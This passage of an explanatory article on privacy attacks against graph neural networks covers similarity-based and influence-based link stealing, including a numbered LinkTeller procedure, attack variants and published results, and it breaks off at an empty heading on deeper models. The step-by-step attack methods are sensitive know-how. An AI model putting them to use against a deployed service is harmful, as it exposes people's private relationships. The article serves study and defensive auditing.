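# Defences against influence-based and link-stealing attacks on machine learning models

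## How graph models use links, and what an attacker can ask them

In a link-stealing attack, an attacker tries to find out which members of a private network are connected by using the predictions of a graph neural network (GNN). A GNN predicts something about each member by combining that member's data with its neighbours' data, and is typically used for fraud detection, product recommendation and healthcare analytics. Since each prediction depends partly on the neighbours, it can reveal who they are. *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2020) described the first attacks of this sort, and later work falls into two families. The attacker guesses that two members are linked if the model's predictions for them are similar (a similarity-based attack) or if changing one member changes the prediction for the other (an influence-based attack). In membership inference,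 a related attack that affects models of every kind, the attacker tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. Defenders can alter the model's predictions, its training or the graph itself, but this usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

### From a graph to a prediction

A graph consists of nodes and the links between them, which many papers call edges. In a social network the nodes are people and a link might be a friendship. Each node also has features, a list of numbers that describe it. An adjacency matrix records the links in a square table with one row and one column per node, with a 1 where two nodes share a link and a 0 everywhere else. Nearly all the entries are 0. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) tests its model on citation networks including Cora, which has 2,708 documents and 5,429 links. Cora has about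 3.7 million possible pairs of documents, so its graph density (the share of all node pairs that have a link) is roughly 0.15 per cent.

In a small example graph, four people form a path A–B–C–D, where each person knows only their immediate neighbours on the path. Each person has one feature, a number between 0 and 1. The model replaces each person's number with the average of that number and the numbers of their direct contacts.

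| Person | Feature | Row of the adjacency matrix (A, B, C, D) | Numbers in the average | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0.8 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.8 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.8, 1, 0.2 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.2 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.2, 0.8, 0.12 | 0.37 |
| D | 0.12 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.12, 0.2 | 0.16 |

The output can stand for the probability that a person belongs to the first of two classes, say people who will renew a subscription.

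Averaging over neighbours is a simple form of message passing, the mechanism that GNNs share. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) describes a general scheme that covers at least eight earlier models. In each round, every node first receives a message from each of its neighbours and adds the messages up. A message function computes each message, which can depend on the current numbers of both nodes and on any data attached to the link between them. An update function then combines the sum with the node's own numbers to produce new ones. Training adjusts both functions.

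Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network, or GCN, is the version that most of the attack papers take as their standard case. One layer of it is

H(l+1) = σ(Â H(l) W(l))

where the l in brackets counts layers. H(l) is a table with one row of numbers per node, as it stands after l layers, and H(0) is simply the table of features. W(l) is a matrix of weights that training sets. Multiplying by it recombines the numbers within each row, with the same weights for every node, and moves nothing between nodes. Â is the adjacency matrix after two changes. Kipf and Welling put a 1 in each diagonal position, so that every node counts as its own neighbour and keeps its own information, and then scale the entries so that nodes with many links do not end up with enormous sums. The entry for two linked nodes becomes 1/√(d₁d₂), where each d is a node's number of links plus one. Finally σ is a fixed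 non-linear function, for instance one that turns every negative number into zero.

Multiplication by Â is the only step in which numbers pass from one node to another, and they pass only along links. That makes the model useful, and it is also where the privacy problem starts. The four-person model is the same formula with one layer, a single weight equal to 1, no σ, and plain averaging in place of Kipf and Welling's scaling. (Their scaling would give the A–B link a weight of about 0.41 in both directions. Averaging gives it 1/2 in A's row and 1/3 in B's.)

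Each layer moves information across one link, so k layers move it across k links. With a second layer, A's output would also depend on C, although A and C are not linked. Wu, He and colleagues (2024) note in *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* that GNNs rarely have more than two layers, because with more layers the neighbourhoods of different nodes soon overlap and their representations become too similar.

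After the last layer, the softmax function turns each node's numbers into positive values that sum to 1. These values are the class probabilities that the model returns for the node. Together they form its prediction vector, which papers on these attacks often call the node's posteriors. For A in the example, the vector is (0.90, 0.10). The links affect this vector both by shaping the weights during training and through Â when the trained model computes a prediction.

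### Who asks, and what a link is worth

*LINKTELLER* (Wu, Long and colleagues, 2021) starts from a case at an international internet company with two divisions. One, called Alice, records which users interact with each other, and the other, called Bob, records what users do. Alice's data would improve Bob's predictions, but privacy concerns prevent Alice from sharing her links. So Bob sends Alice the features and known labels of a set of users, and Alice trains a GNN on these and her links, then opens a query service. When Bob later submits the features of other users, the service combines them with Alice's links among those users and returns one prediction vector for each user.

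Bob has black-box access, meaning that he chooses the inputs and receives the outputs but never sees a link, a weight or the design of the model. Wu, Long and colleagues also suggest that Facebook's advertising department could be in Bob's position, holding public features of individuals while another department holds the friendships. An outside party can have the same view, as in a case that He and colleagues describe. A social network uses another company's tool to train a detector of fake accounts, and sends some of the predictions back so that the company can debug it. In all these cases the possible attacker is a legitimate user of the answers, so a login check does not help much and protection has to come from what the answers contain.

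An attacker who steals links from social data learns who is connected to whom, and often that relationship is itself the secret. In March 2025 CBS News reported, in *Mike Waltz's Venmo account showed his contacts*, that anyone could see the US national security adviser's contact list on the payment app. The list included journalists, officials and serving members of the military. There was no sign that Waltz had ever used the account to send or receive a payment, yet security experts thought such information could be useful to foreign intelligence services. A privacy setting exposed the list, with no model involved, but a successful link-stealing attack produces the same kind of list.

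Larger pieces of a graph can identify people whose names are missing. Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, used the phone records of 43,606 subscribers. Given one week of calls and texts by a person and that person's contacts, their method picked the person out of a pseudonymous dataset from an earlier week 52 per cent of the time. With only the person's own interactions, the rate was 15 per cent. The records included times, directions and call lengths, which stolen links would lack, so an attacker with only links would probably succeed less often. The researchers also cite earlier studies that predicted people's partners and wealth from interaction data.

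Some harms concern the network as a whole. In *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks*, Fu, Hong and colleagues (2025) point out that a recovered graph shows its communities and who is central to them, and that someone planning to attack a computer network would want to know how its machines connect. Links can be valuable even when they don't involve people. He and colleagues treat the theft of a chemical network as a loss of intellectual property because finding out which molecules interact takes expensive experiments.

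### What a caller can send

The form of a query depends on whether the model must handle nodes that were absent from training. In the transductive setting, the model trains on the whole graph, including the unlabelled nodes, and then predicts labels for those same nodes. Kipf and Welling's Cora experiment worked this way, using all the documents and citations but only 20 labels per class. A caller only needs to supply a node's identifier, and the answer already reflects all of that node's links.

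In the inductive setting, the model has to handle nodes or whole graphs that arrive later, as when a social network gains users. Wu, Long and colleagues also trained a model on friendships between users of the streaming site Twitch in one country and applied it to users in five others. The formula needs each new node's neighbours, and papers differ on who provides them. In LINKTELLER, the owner does, from an up-to-date private graph. Wu, He and colleagues regard both this and permission to query the same nodes repeatedly as strong assumptions. In their version, the caller must submit either a small graph built around the node or the node alone. The small graph omits the suspected link, so the link cannot affect the answer through Â at query time, and an attacker has to rely on traces left by training and on similarities between the nodes.

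| Study | What the caller sends | Who supplies the neighbours | Links at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | A node's identifier | The owner | Those in the training graph |
| Wu, Long and colleagues (inductive case) | Features for a set of nodes, repeatedly | The owner | Those among the submitted nodes |
| Wu, He and colleagues | A small graph around a node, once per node | The caller | Those in the training graph |

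Someone assessing a deployed model should first work out which row it resembles. Neptune ML, a graph-learning service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), shows that the owner-supplied version is used in practice. According to AWS's *Making predictions based on evolving graph data*, the service by default looks up predictions it computed at training time, which is the transductive case. It can also run inductively, assembling the relevant neighbourhood from the current graph itself. In the examples in AWS's *Gremlin node classification queries in Neptune ML*, a caller names some nodes and receives a class for each, with a confidence score on request. In one example, the user adds a new node, links it to two existing ones and immediately asks for a prediction.

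Two defaults limit what such a caller sees. According to AWS's *Neptune ML predicates used in Gremlin inference queries*, a query returns only one class per node unless the caller raises the limit, which can go up to 100. For many models, 100 would be enough for the full prediction vector. Inductive queries also sample neighbours at random, so repeating a query can return slightly different scores, though the caller can switch off most of that variation. The attack papers usually assume full vectors, and Fu and colleagues also assume unlimited queries. Neptune queries run against the graph database itself, so a user with broad rights there could presumably just read the links. The leak matters once a company builds an application on Neptune that passes on the predictions but withholds the graph.

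### Two meanings of influence

"Influence" refers to two different quantities in this literature, and it is easy to mistakenly apply a result about one to the other.

The influence of one node on another is how much the prediction for the second changes when the first node's features change and the model stays fixed. Wu, Long and colleagues define it as the rate of change when the first node's features grow by a tiny proportion. Someone with black-box access who is allowed to alter features can estimate it by querying the model before and after a change. Influence-based attacks on links use this quantity.

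Training-record influence is the effect of a single training record on a model's parameters and predictions. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) ask how these would differ if the record had been absent or had counted for slightly more. An exact answer requires retraining without the record, so they estimate it from derivatives of the training loss. That takes access to the model's gradients, which Bob does not have. Training-record influence is relevant to membership inference.

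The four-person model shows the difference between the two. Its only weight is fixed at 1 rather than trained, so no record influences its parameters, but B's feature still affects A's output.

Deleting a node from a GNN's training graph also removes its links and so changes its neighbours' representations, whereas deleting a photograph from a set of training images leaves the other images unchanged. A single node therefore affects several terms of the training loss, as *DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs* (2025) explains. The usual formula for training-record influence does not account for this. *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements* (2022) gives a corrected approximation for removing a node or a link, derived for a simplified graph convolution.

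### Scoring the guesses

An attacker typically scores every pair of nodes and guesses a link wherever the score passes some threshold. Suppose an attacker guesses the links A–B and A–C in the four-person path. Three of the six possible pairs are actually linked: A–B, B–C and C–D.

- Precision is the share of guessed links that exist, here one in two.
- Recall is the share of existing links that the attacker guesses, here one in three.
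- The false-positive rate is the share of unlinked pairs that the attacker wrongly guesses, here one in three.
- AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a random linked pair scores higher than a random unlinked pair (0.5 for blind guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking).

Precision, recall and the false-positive rate all depend on where the attacker sets the threshold. AUC summarises performance across all thresholds, and He and colleagues mainly report it because their simplest attacker has no known links to help it choose a threshold.

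## Inferring links from similar predictions

Similarity-based attacks work because a GNN mixes the numbers of linked nodes, which tends to make their predictions alike.

In the four-person path A–B–C–D, the model's outputs were 0.90, 0.67, 0.37 and 0.16. The table compares the gaps between these outputs (before rounding) with the gaps between the input features.

| Pair | Linked? | Gap between features | Gap between outputs |
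|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | Yes | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| B–C | Yes | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| C–D | Yes | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| A–C | No | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| B–D | No | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| A–D | No | 0.88 | 0.74 |

The outputs of linked pairs differ by 0.21 to 0.29, and those of unlinked pairs by 0.51 to 0.74. Any threshold between 0.29 and 0.51 therefore recovers all three links with no false positives, so the AUC is 1.

The features alone would also have ranked the pairs correctly, since people in this example mostly know others like themselves. But B and C know each other even though their features differ by 0.60, almost as much as those of B and D, who don't, so someone with only the features could easily miss the link. The model's predictions for B and C differ by only 0.29, which makes the link obvious. Anyone judging a real model needs to work out how much the predictions reveal beyond what an attacker could have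 guessed from the features.

### Testing a model with distances alone

A defender can run the same test on a real model, and has the advantage of knowing the true links.

1. Query the model for every node and collect the prediction vectors exactly as callers receive them.
2. List the linked pairs and draw an equal number of unlinked pairs at random.
3. Compute the distance between the two prediction vectors in each pair.
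4. Compute the AUC, treating a smaller distance as a stronger sign of a link.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the nodes' features in place of their predictions.

The first four steps are essentially Attack-0, the simplest of the eight attacks with which He and colleagues began the field. They tested it on three citation networks and five chemical datasets, against a two-layer GCN trained on labels for 10 per cent of the nodes. Of the eight distance measures they tried, correlation distance worked best on every dataset. For prediction vectors u and v, with means ū and v̄, it is

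1 − (u − ū)·(v − v̄) / (‖u − ū‖ ‖v − v̄‖)

which is 0 when the two vectors rise and fall together and 2 when they do the opposite. The choice of measure matters a lot. On the citation network Citeseer, correlation distance gave an AUC of 0.959. Canberra distance, which divides the difference in each entry by the sum of the two entries and so gives tiny probabilities as much weight as large ones, gave 0.801.

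However, correlation distance is a poor choice for a model with only two classes. The two probabilities sum to 1, so subtracting their mean leaves only two possible directions. The distance is therefore always 0 or 2 and shows only whether both nodes have the same predicted class. In the four-person example, A–B and C–D would have a distance of 0, but the linked pair B–C would have a distance of 2, the same as the unlinked pairs. The plain gap works better there.

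An attacker also has to decide where to put the threshold. He and colleagues suggest using K-means clustering to split the distances into two groups, then guessing that every pair in the group with the smaller average distance has a link. On Citeseer, this found 99 per cent of the links with a precision of 0.79. On the five chemical datasets, precision was only 0.50 to 0.56. Half of the test pairs had links, so an attacker who declared every pair linked would have scored 0.50. Clustering therefore failed on the chemical data, even on COX2, where the AUC was fairly high at 0.867.

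The even split between linked and unlinked pairs also makes the attack look more accurate than it would be on real graphs, where few pairs are linked. On Cora, clustering reached a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.78, which implies it accepted about 28 per cent of unlinked pairs. Across all 3.7 million pairs in Cora, that would produce about a million false links alongside some 5,200 true ones. An attacker could use a stricter threshold, but figures for the citation network Pubmed suggest the benefit would be limited. The AUC there was 0.874 overall but only 0.608 among pairs whose predictions were less than 0.01 apart, so distance did little to identify links among the most similar pairs.

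### What background knowledge adds

He and colleagues consider three things that an attacker might have besides the predictions: the nodes' features (which they call attributes), part of the private graph, and a shadow dataset. Each can be present or absent, which gives eight attacks.

| Attack | Node features | Part of the graph | Shadow dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | No | No |
| 1 | No | No | Yes |
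| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A shadow dataset is a separate graph whose links the attacker knows, such as a public citation network. In Attack-1, the attacker trains a GNN, called the shadow model, on this dataset and collects the model's prediction vectors. The attacker then uses pairs of nodes from the shadow graph as labelled examples to train an attack classifier, a small neural network that distinguishes linked pairs from unlinked ones. The attacker applies this classifier to pairs of predictions from the target model.

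The two models often have different numbers of classes, so the classifier can't take the prediction vectors directly. He and colleagues instead give it twelve numbers for each pair of nodes. Eight are the distances from Attack-0. The other four are the average, product, absolute difference and squared difference of the two vectors' entropies. Entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where the pᵢ are the class probabilities. It is low when the model puts nearly all the probability on one class and high when it spreads it out. All twelve numbers stay the same if the two nodes swap places.

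In Attack-6, the attacker knows the features and part of the target graph. The known links supply training examples from the target model itself, so the classifier can also compare the prediction vectors entry by entry. The attacker also trains a reference model, an ordinary neural network that predicts the same classes from the features alone. If the target model's predictions for two nodes are much closer than the reference model's, a link may be the cause, as with B and C. For each pair of nodes, the classifier receives comparisons of their target-model predictions, reference-model predictions and raw features.

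| Dataset | Attack-0 | Attack-1, best shadow dataset | Attack-3 | Attack-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 0.691 | 0.730 | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| COX2 | 0.867 | 0.832 | 0.939 | 0.987 |
| DHFR | 0.765 | 0.771 | 0.934 | 0.992 |
| ENZYMES | 0.630 | 0.747 | 0.882 | 0.891 |
| PROTEINS_full | 0.815 | 0.823 | 0.958 | 0.999 |
| Citeseer | 0.959 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.981 |
| Cora | 0.929 | 0.942 | 0.954 | 0.964 |
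| Pubmed | 0.874 | 0.885 | 0.947 | 0.970 |

*AUC on balanced test pairs, from He and colleagues. The first five datasets are chemical and the last three are citation networks.*

Knowing some of the true links helps the attacker most. Attack-3, which uses only the predictions and part of the graph, scored at least 0.88 in every test. The attacker in these tests knew half the links, which is a large share, but He and colleagues report that the size of the share made little difference.

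The figures for Attack-1 overstate what a real attacker could expect, because they come from the best of seven shadow datasets for each target and a real attacker wouldn't know which one was best. On Citeseer, the average AUC over all seven is 0.88, well below the 0.959 that plain distance achieves with no shadow data. Data from the same field usually worked best. For example, Cora was the best shadow dataset for Citeseer, and Citeseer was the best for Cora. On ENZYMES, the AUC ranged from 0.51 to 0.75 depending on the shadow dataset.

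A threshold learned on shadow data can also fail even when the attack ranks node pairs well. Attack-5 on PROTEINS_full, with COX2 as the shadow dataset, had an AUC of 0.981 but found only 6 per cent of the links, because the classifier's threshold was far too strict for the new data. This failure gives a defender little protection, since an attacker who learned a few true links could adjust the threshold.

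Giving the attacker more knowledge did not always improve the result. Attack-7 generally did worse than Attack-6 despite having a shadow dataset as well, because using both sources meant dropping the entry-by-entry comparisons.

### When the caller supplies the neighbourhood

He and colleagues attacked transductive models. Wu, He and colleagues attacked inductive models, where the attacker supplies the node's neighbourhood but leaves out the suspected link. They compared three kinds of query. A 0-hop query contains only the node's features, with a link from the node to itself so that the input still counts as a graph. A 1-hop query adds the node's known neighbours, and a 2-hop query also adds their neighbours. The attacker also needs a shadow dataset, which the researchers made by splitting each dataset in half and giving one half to the attacker.

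They tested ten attacks, whose numbers do not correspond to those used by He and colleagues. The three prediction-only attacks compare predictions from 0-hop, 1-hop or 2-hop queries. The seven combined attacks add the nodes' features, measures of the graph such as the number of neighbours two nodes share, or both. The tests covered three citation networks, two networks of Amazon products that customers bought together, and a social network of people who use the music service LastFM.

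A 0-hop prediction uses no data from a node's neighbours. Attacks using only these predictions still reached AUCs between 0.77 and 0.88 when the target and shadow models both used GraphSAGE, a GNN design intended for new nodes. Adding direct neighbours raised the AUC on five of the six datasets, by up to 0.04. Extending to two hops added only another 0.0015 on average, so an attacker gains little from mapping a wider area.

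The attacks could work with fairly poor shadow data. With a fifth of the original shadow nodes, the 1-hop attack lost less than four points on every dataset, though with a tenth it fell from 0.87 to 0.73 on LastFM. In a version of the attack that used similarity measures, shadow data from a different field often worked as well as data from the same field, unlike in the earlier experiments on transductive models. The shadow model's design mattered mainly on denser graphs. On the Amazon photo products, the 0-hop attack dropped from 0.88 to 0.72 when the shadow model used a different GNN design from the target. Returning only class labels gave little protection on most datasets.

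### What the model adds to ordinary link prediction

Link prediction, the task of guessing missing links from features and known links, long predates GNNs. An attack shows a leak from the model only if it does better than link prediction that doesn't use the model.

He and colleagues compared their attacks with a classifier that used three measures of the known part of the graph: how many neighbours two nodes share, what fraction of their combined neighbours those are, and the product of their numbers of links. Most of the attacks did better than the classifier, including all eight on COX2. But this comparison leaves out the nodes' features. In Attack-2, where the attacker has features and predictions but no known links, comparing only the features gave the best result on six of the eight datasets. On those six, an attacker who has the features and infers links from distances may not need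 the model at all.

Wu, He and colleagues made a stronger comparison by training classifiers on features, graph measures or both, then checking how much the predictions added.

| Dataset | Features only | Features and 0-hop predictions | Best without predictions | Best with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.748 | 0.876 | 0.820 | 0.909 |
| Pubmed | 0.876 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.939 |
| DBLP | 0.692 | 0.834 | 0.804 | 0.929 |
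| Amazon photo | 0.813 | 0.892 | 0.930 | 0.968 |
| Amazon computers | 0.821 | 0.869 | 0.932 | 0.956 |
| LastFM | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.866 | 0.930 |

*AUC, from Wu, He and colleagues. The first two columns of figures are for an attacker with no knowledge of the target graph. In the last two the attacker may also know the nodes' neighbourhoods.*

The model's predictions improved the AUC by 1 to 14 points for an attacker without graph knowledge, and by 2 to 13 points for one who knew the neighbourhoods. The model may contribute somewhat less than this, because the comparison classifiers seem to have been weak. Adding features to the graph measures made these classifiers worse on Cora and both Amazon datasets (on Amazon computers the AUC fell from 0.932 to 0.863), although a well-trained classifier could have ignored the features.

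The average gain also doesn't show that the predictions help most with links between users whose features differ. Wu, He and colleagues sorted the real links in LastFM into ten groups by how similar the two users' features were. The classifiers that relied on features did much worse on the least similar users, while the prediction-only attacks stayed roughly steady. Links like the one between B and C, which nobody would guess from the features, may well be the ones that people most want to keep private.

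Wu, He and colleagues suggest that the model memorises such links during training. But its predictions could also reveal links it hasn't memorised. A GNN turns long lists of features into a few class probabilities and discards details that don't help to predict the class. If most links join nodes of the same class, the probabilities will be a better guide to links than the raw features. A defender could test this by retraining the model without some of the links and checking whether the nodes they joined still look linked. If they do, deleting a sensitive link from the training graph won't hide it.

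The same question arises when a language model supplies the features. In *Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied GNNs for graphs whose nodes come with text, such as paper abstracts or user profiles. They combined six ways of turning text into features with seven GNN designs. Some methods took features straight from a language model, while others first had a language model write an explanation or key phrases. The usual alternative was a simpler encoding based on word counts or a fixed vector for each word.

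Richer text features made the GNNs more accurate, sometimes much more so. On Tape-Arxiv23, a set of recent research papers, accuracy rose from 55 to as much as 72 per cent. But attacks based on the distance between predictions also generally became more successful, by similar amounts across the different language-model methods. On Tape-Arxiv23, linked nodes moved closer together in the model's internal representation and unlinked nodes moved further apart. A team that upgrades its text features should therefore rerun the similarity test, even if the graph and the GNN design stay the same.

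The audit changes the features while keeping the attacks fixed, so it doesn't show how much of the increase comes from the GNN. Better text features presumably make links easier to guess without any model, since related papers have related abstracts. The attacks also used Manhattan and Euclidean distance rather than correlation distance, the strongest measure in the 2020 experiments, so they may understate the leak. The main tests used older language models, such as LLaMA-2-7B and GPT-3.5-Turbo, though the researchers also tried three more recent ones.

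### When linked nodes tend to differ

Similarity-based attacks rely on homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to be alike. A common measure is edge homophily, the share of links that join two nodes of the same class. The opposite tendency is heterophily. In an online marketplace, for instance, buyers mostly link to sellers, so a model that predicts who is a buyer should give most linked accounts opposite labels.

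In *Beyond Homophily*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a similarity test on nine graphs with edge homophily from 0.09 to 0.91. They used a GCN and GPR-GNN, which learns how much weight to give neighbours at each distance and handles heterophily better than a GCN.

| Graph | Edge homophily | AUC from GCN predictions | AUC from GPR-GNN predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (citations) | 0.81 | 0.712 | 0.500 |
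| USA (air routes) | 0.70 | 0.826 | 0.275 |
| Wisconsin (web pages) | 0.19 | 0.572 | 0.407 |
| Texas (web pages) | 0.13 | 0.270 | 0.660 |
| Cornell (web pages) | 0.09 | 0.316 | 0.448 |

An AUC of 0.27 means that linked pairs usually had less similar predictions than unlinked ones. An attacker who realised this could guess links where predictions differ most and get an AUC of 0.73. A defender should therefore worry about any score far above or below 0.5. The results for the two models also show that homophily alone doesn't determine whether a graph is safe. On the air-route graph, guessing links from similar predictions worked well against the GCN but did worse than chance against GPR-GNN.

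The number of classes also affects how well matching labels predict links. Polblogs, a network of political blogs, has the highest edge homophily of the nine graphs, at 0.91, but guessing links from matching true labels gave an AUC of 0.71 there, compared with 0.82 on Cora. Polblogs has only two classes, so many unlinked blogs also share a label.

Zhou and colleagues scored each pair by multiplying the two prediction vectors entry by entry and adding the results. This score depends on confidence as well as similarity. Two identical vectors of (0.5, 0.5) score 0.50, while the different vectors of A and B in the four-person example score 0.63. The scoring rule probably explains much of the gap between their 0.743 for GCN predictions on Citeseer and the 0.959 that He and colleagues got from correlation distance, although the two teams also trained their models differently. If an attack using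 one similarity measure performs poorly, that is weak evidence that the model is safe.

An attacker with white-box access, who holds the trained weights and can run the model on any graph, can search for a graph that would explain the model's behaviour without assuming that linked nodes are alike. In MC-GRA, an attack proposed by Zhou and colleagues, the attacker first guesses the probability of a link between each pair of nodes. The attacker then draws a graph from these probabilities, runs the target model on it and compares the results with the predictions or internal representations that the owner has released. The attacker adjusts the probabilities slightly to improve the match and repeats the process. A penalty pushes each probability towards 0 or 1.

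A variant for heterophilic graphs, MC-GRA+, also favours links between nodes with different predicted classes. This can mislead the attacker if the model's predictions are inaccurate. The variant treats every pair of different classes alike, though some pairs may be far more likely to be linked than others. Zhou and colleagues report the largest relative gains over earlier methods on heterophilic graphs, as well as an AUC above 0.9 on Cora. The computation for each round of the attack grows with the square of the number of nodes, and the largest graph in their tests had 3,327 nodes. They also propose a way to train models that resist the attack.

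## Inferring links from the influence of one node on another

Influence-based attacks can work whether or not linked nodes resemble each other. When the model's owner supplies the links, a change to one node's data can affect another node's prediction only through those links. So if the prediction changes, a chain of links connects the two nodes.

### How LinkTeller works

Wu, Long and colleagues turned this idea into an attack called LinkTeller. Bob needs only his black-box access, as long as he can change the features he submits and query the model repeatedly.

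1. Submit the features of all the nodes and record the prediction vectors.
2. Multiply every feature of one node, v, by (1 + Δ), where Δ is a small number. Leave the other nodes alone.
3. Submit the features again, subtract the old predictions from the new ones and divide by Δ.
4. For each other node u, square the entries of the resulting vector, add them up and take the square root. This is the influence of v on u.
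5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for every node.
6. Rank the pairs by influence and guess that the top k̂·n(n−1)/2 have links, where n is the number of nodes and k̂ is a guess at the graph density.

In the four-person path A–B–C–D, suppose Bob raises C's feature by 10 per cent, from 0.20 to 0.22. B's output is an average of three numbers, so it rises by a third of 0.02, or about 0.007. D's output is an average of two numbers and rises by 0.01. A's output stays exactly the same. Dividing by Δ = 0.1 gives C an influence of about 0.07 on B, 0.10 on D and zero on A. (These figures follow only the first class probability. The second moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.)

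Doing the same for all four people gives a non-zero influence for A–B, B–C and C–D and zero for every other pair. Bob has recovered the whole graph, including the link between B and C, whose features are very different. He doesn't need to guess the graph's density, because any influence above zero means a link.

### Why distance matters

Real models usually have more than one layer, which makes the results harder to interpret. Wu, Long and colleagues prove that in a k-layer GCN, nodes more than k links apart do not influence each other.

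The proof tracks the change through the model. At the start, the altered and unaltered feature tables differ only in v's row. Multiplying by the adjacency matrix spreads the difference to the rows of v's neighbours. No other step moves information between rows, so after k layers the difference has reached only nodes within k links of v.

For a two-layer model, this rules out every pair more than two links apart. In a sparse graph such as Cora, where a document has about four links on average, that should be the great majority of pairs. It helps less in a social network with a few very popular users, because a large share of pairs may be within two links of each other.

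But the theorem doesn't distinguish a direct link from a shared contact. Adding a second averaging layer to the four-person model shows the problem.

| Pair | Linked? | Influence with one layer | Influence with two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | Yes | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| B–C | Yes | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| C–D | Yes | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| B–D | No | 0 | 0.13 |
| A–C | No | 0 | 0.11 |
| A–D | No | 0 | 0 |

*Each figure is the larger of the pair's two influences, since each person can influence the other.*

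With two layers, A and D still have no influence on each other, but B–D and A–C now score higher than the real link C–D. If Bob correctly guessed that half the pairs have links, he would pick A–B, B–C and B–D, and B–D would be wrong. The error occurs because the features differ in size. Ten per cent of B's 0.80 is a much bigger change than ten per cent of C's 0.20, so B appears to have a strong influence on every node it can reach. If all four people had the same feature, the three real links would rank first.

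Wu, Long and colleagues acknowledge that direct links aren't guaranteed to have the largest influence, but argue that training usually produces weights that favour direct neighbours, which makes the ranking good enough in practice. Zero influence also doesn't prove that a link is absent. If all of a node's features are zero, multiplying them by 1.1 changes nothing, so the node will seem to have no influence on other nodes.

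### Results on samples of 500 nodes

The main tests used two-layer GCNs and three random samples of 500 nodes from each graph. Five of the graphs were the Twitch friendship networks. The other two datasets were PPI, which records interactions between proteins, and Flickr, which links photographs that have something in common, such as a location. The table gives the results, rounded to one significant figure, for an attacker who knew the true density.

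| Graph | Pairs with a link (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| twitch-RU | 0.43 | 71.8 | 78.5 |
| twitch-DE | 0.32 | 81.2 | 77.2 |
| twitch-FR | 0.53 | 84.1 | 78.2 |
| twitch-ENGB | 0.15 | 67.9 | 72.9 |
| twitch-PTBR | 1.6 | 78.7 | 80.3 |
| PPI | 0.20 | 89.5 | 91.9 |
| Flickr | 0.01 | 33.8 | 32.1 |

*LinkTeller's results for nodes sampled without regard to their number of links, from Wu, Long and colleagues.*

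The second column is also the precision of random guessing. A sample of 500 nodes contains 124,750 pairs, of which about 540 are linked in twitch-RU. LinkTeller found roughly 420 of those and wrongly identified about 165 other pairs as linked. Unlike the balanced tests of similarity-based attacks, these samples keep the real proportion of linked pairs, so the precision is close to what an attacker would get.

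For comparison, Wu, Long and colleagues ran one of the similarity-based attacks of He and colleagues, which ranks pairs of nodes by the correlation distance between their predictions. Its precision was at most 0.3 per cent on the Twitch graphs and PPI. Correlation distance is a poor choice for a model with only two classes, so the Twitch results aren't a fair test of similarity. The PPI result is more informative, because that model predicts 121 labels. The attack ranked PPI pairs somewhat better than chance, with an AUC of 0.64 against LinkTeller's 1.00, but so few pairs have links that almost all its guesses were wrong.

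The Flickr result is weaker and less certain. At a density of 0.01 per cent, a sample contains only about 12 links, and precision varied between samples with a standard deviation of 13 points. The researchers suggest that the Flickr model had learned little about the structure of such a sparse graph, so its predictions revealed less about it.

Samples of only poorly connected or only well-connected nodes gave broadly similar results, except on Flickr. On twitch-RU, precision for well-connected users rose to 89.7 per cent while recall fell to 65.7 per cent. Much of that shift comes from rounding the density from 1.4 to 1 per cent, which made the attacker label too few pairs as linked.

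Two details of these tests matter to a defender. First, the Twitch model was trained on users in Spain, while the attacker stole links between users in other countries, so the model couldn't have memorised those links. They leaked because the service used them to compute its answers. To hide a sensitive link, the owner would have had to remove it from the graph behind the query service rather than from the training graph. Second, an ordinary neural network that ignored the links made better predictions on PPI than the GCN did. The GCN's owner would have exposed nearly every link in the sample without gaining any accuracy.

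### What happens if the density guess is wrong

The attacker needs the density only to decide where to cut off the ranking. A poor guess leaves the order of the pairs unchanged.

| Guessed density | twitch-RU precision | twitch-RU recall | PPI precision | PPI recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the true value | 95.1 | 26.0 | 99.5 | 25.9 |
| Half | 87.9 | 48.1 | 99.5 | 51.5 |
| The true value | 71.8 | 78.5 | 89.5 | 91.9 |
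| Double | 43.5 | 95.0 | 49.0 | 100.0 |
| Four times | 22.5 | 98.1 | 24.5 | 100.0 |

*Percentages for the same samples as above, from Wu, Long and colleagues.*

Most of the loss follows arithmetically from the number of pairs the attacker names. An attacker who names four times as many pairs as there are links can't have a precision much above 25 per cent, and one who names a quarter as many can't find much more than a quarter of the links. The first row is probably the most worrying for a defender, because an attacker who knows nothing about the density can guess low and get a short list of links that is almost entirely correct.

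Wu, Long and colleagues suggest that an attacker can improve the guess of the graph's density by using that of a similar public graph, or by starting low and raising the guess until a link the attacker already knows appears on the list of inferred links.

### Deeper models and other designs

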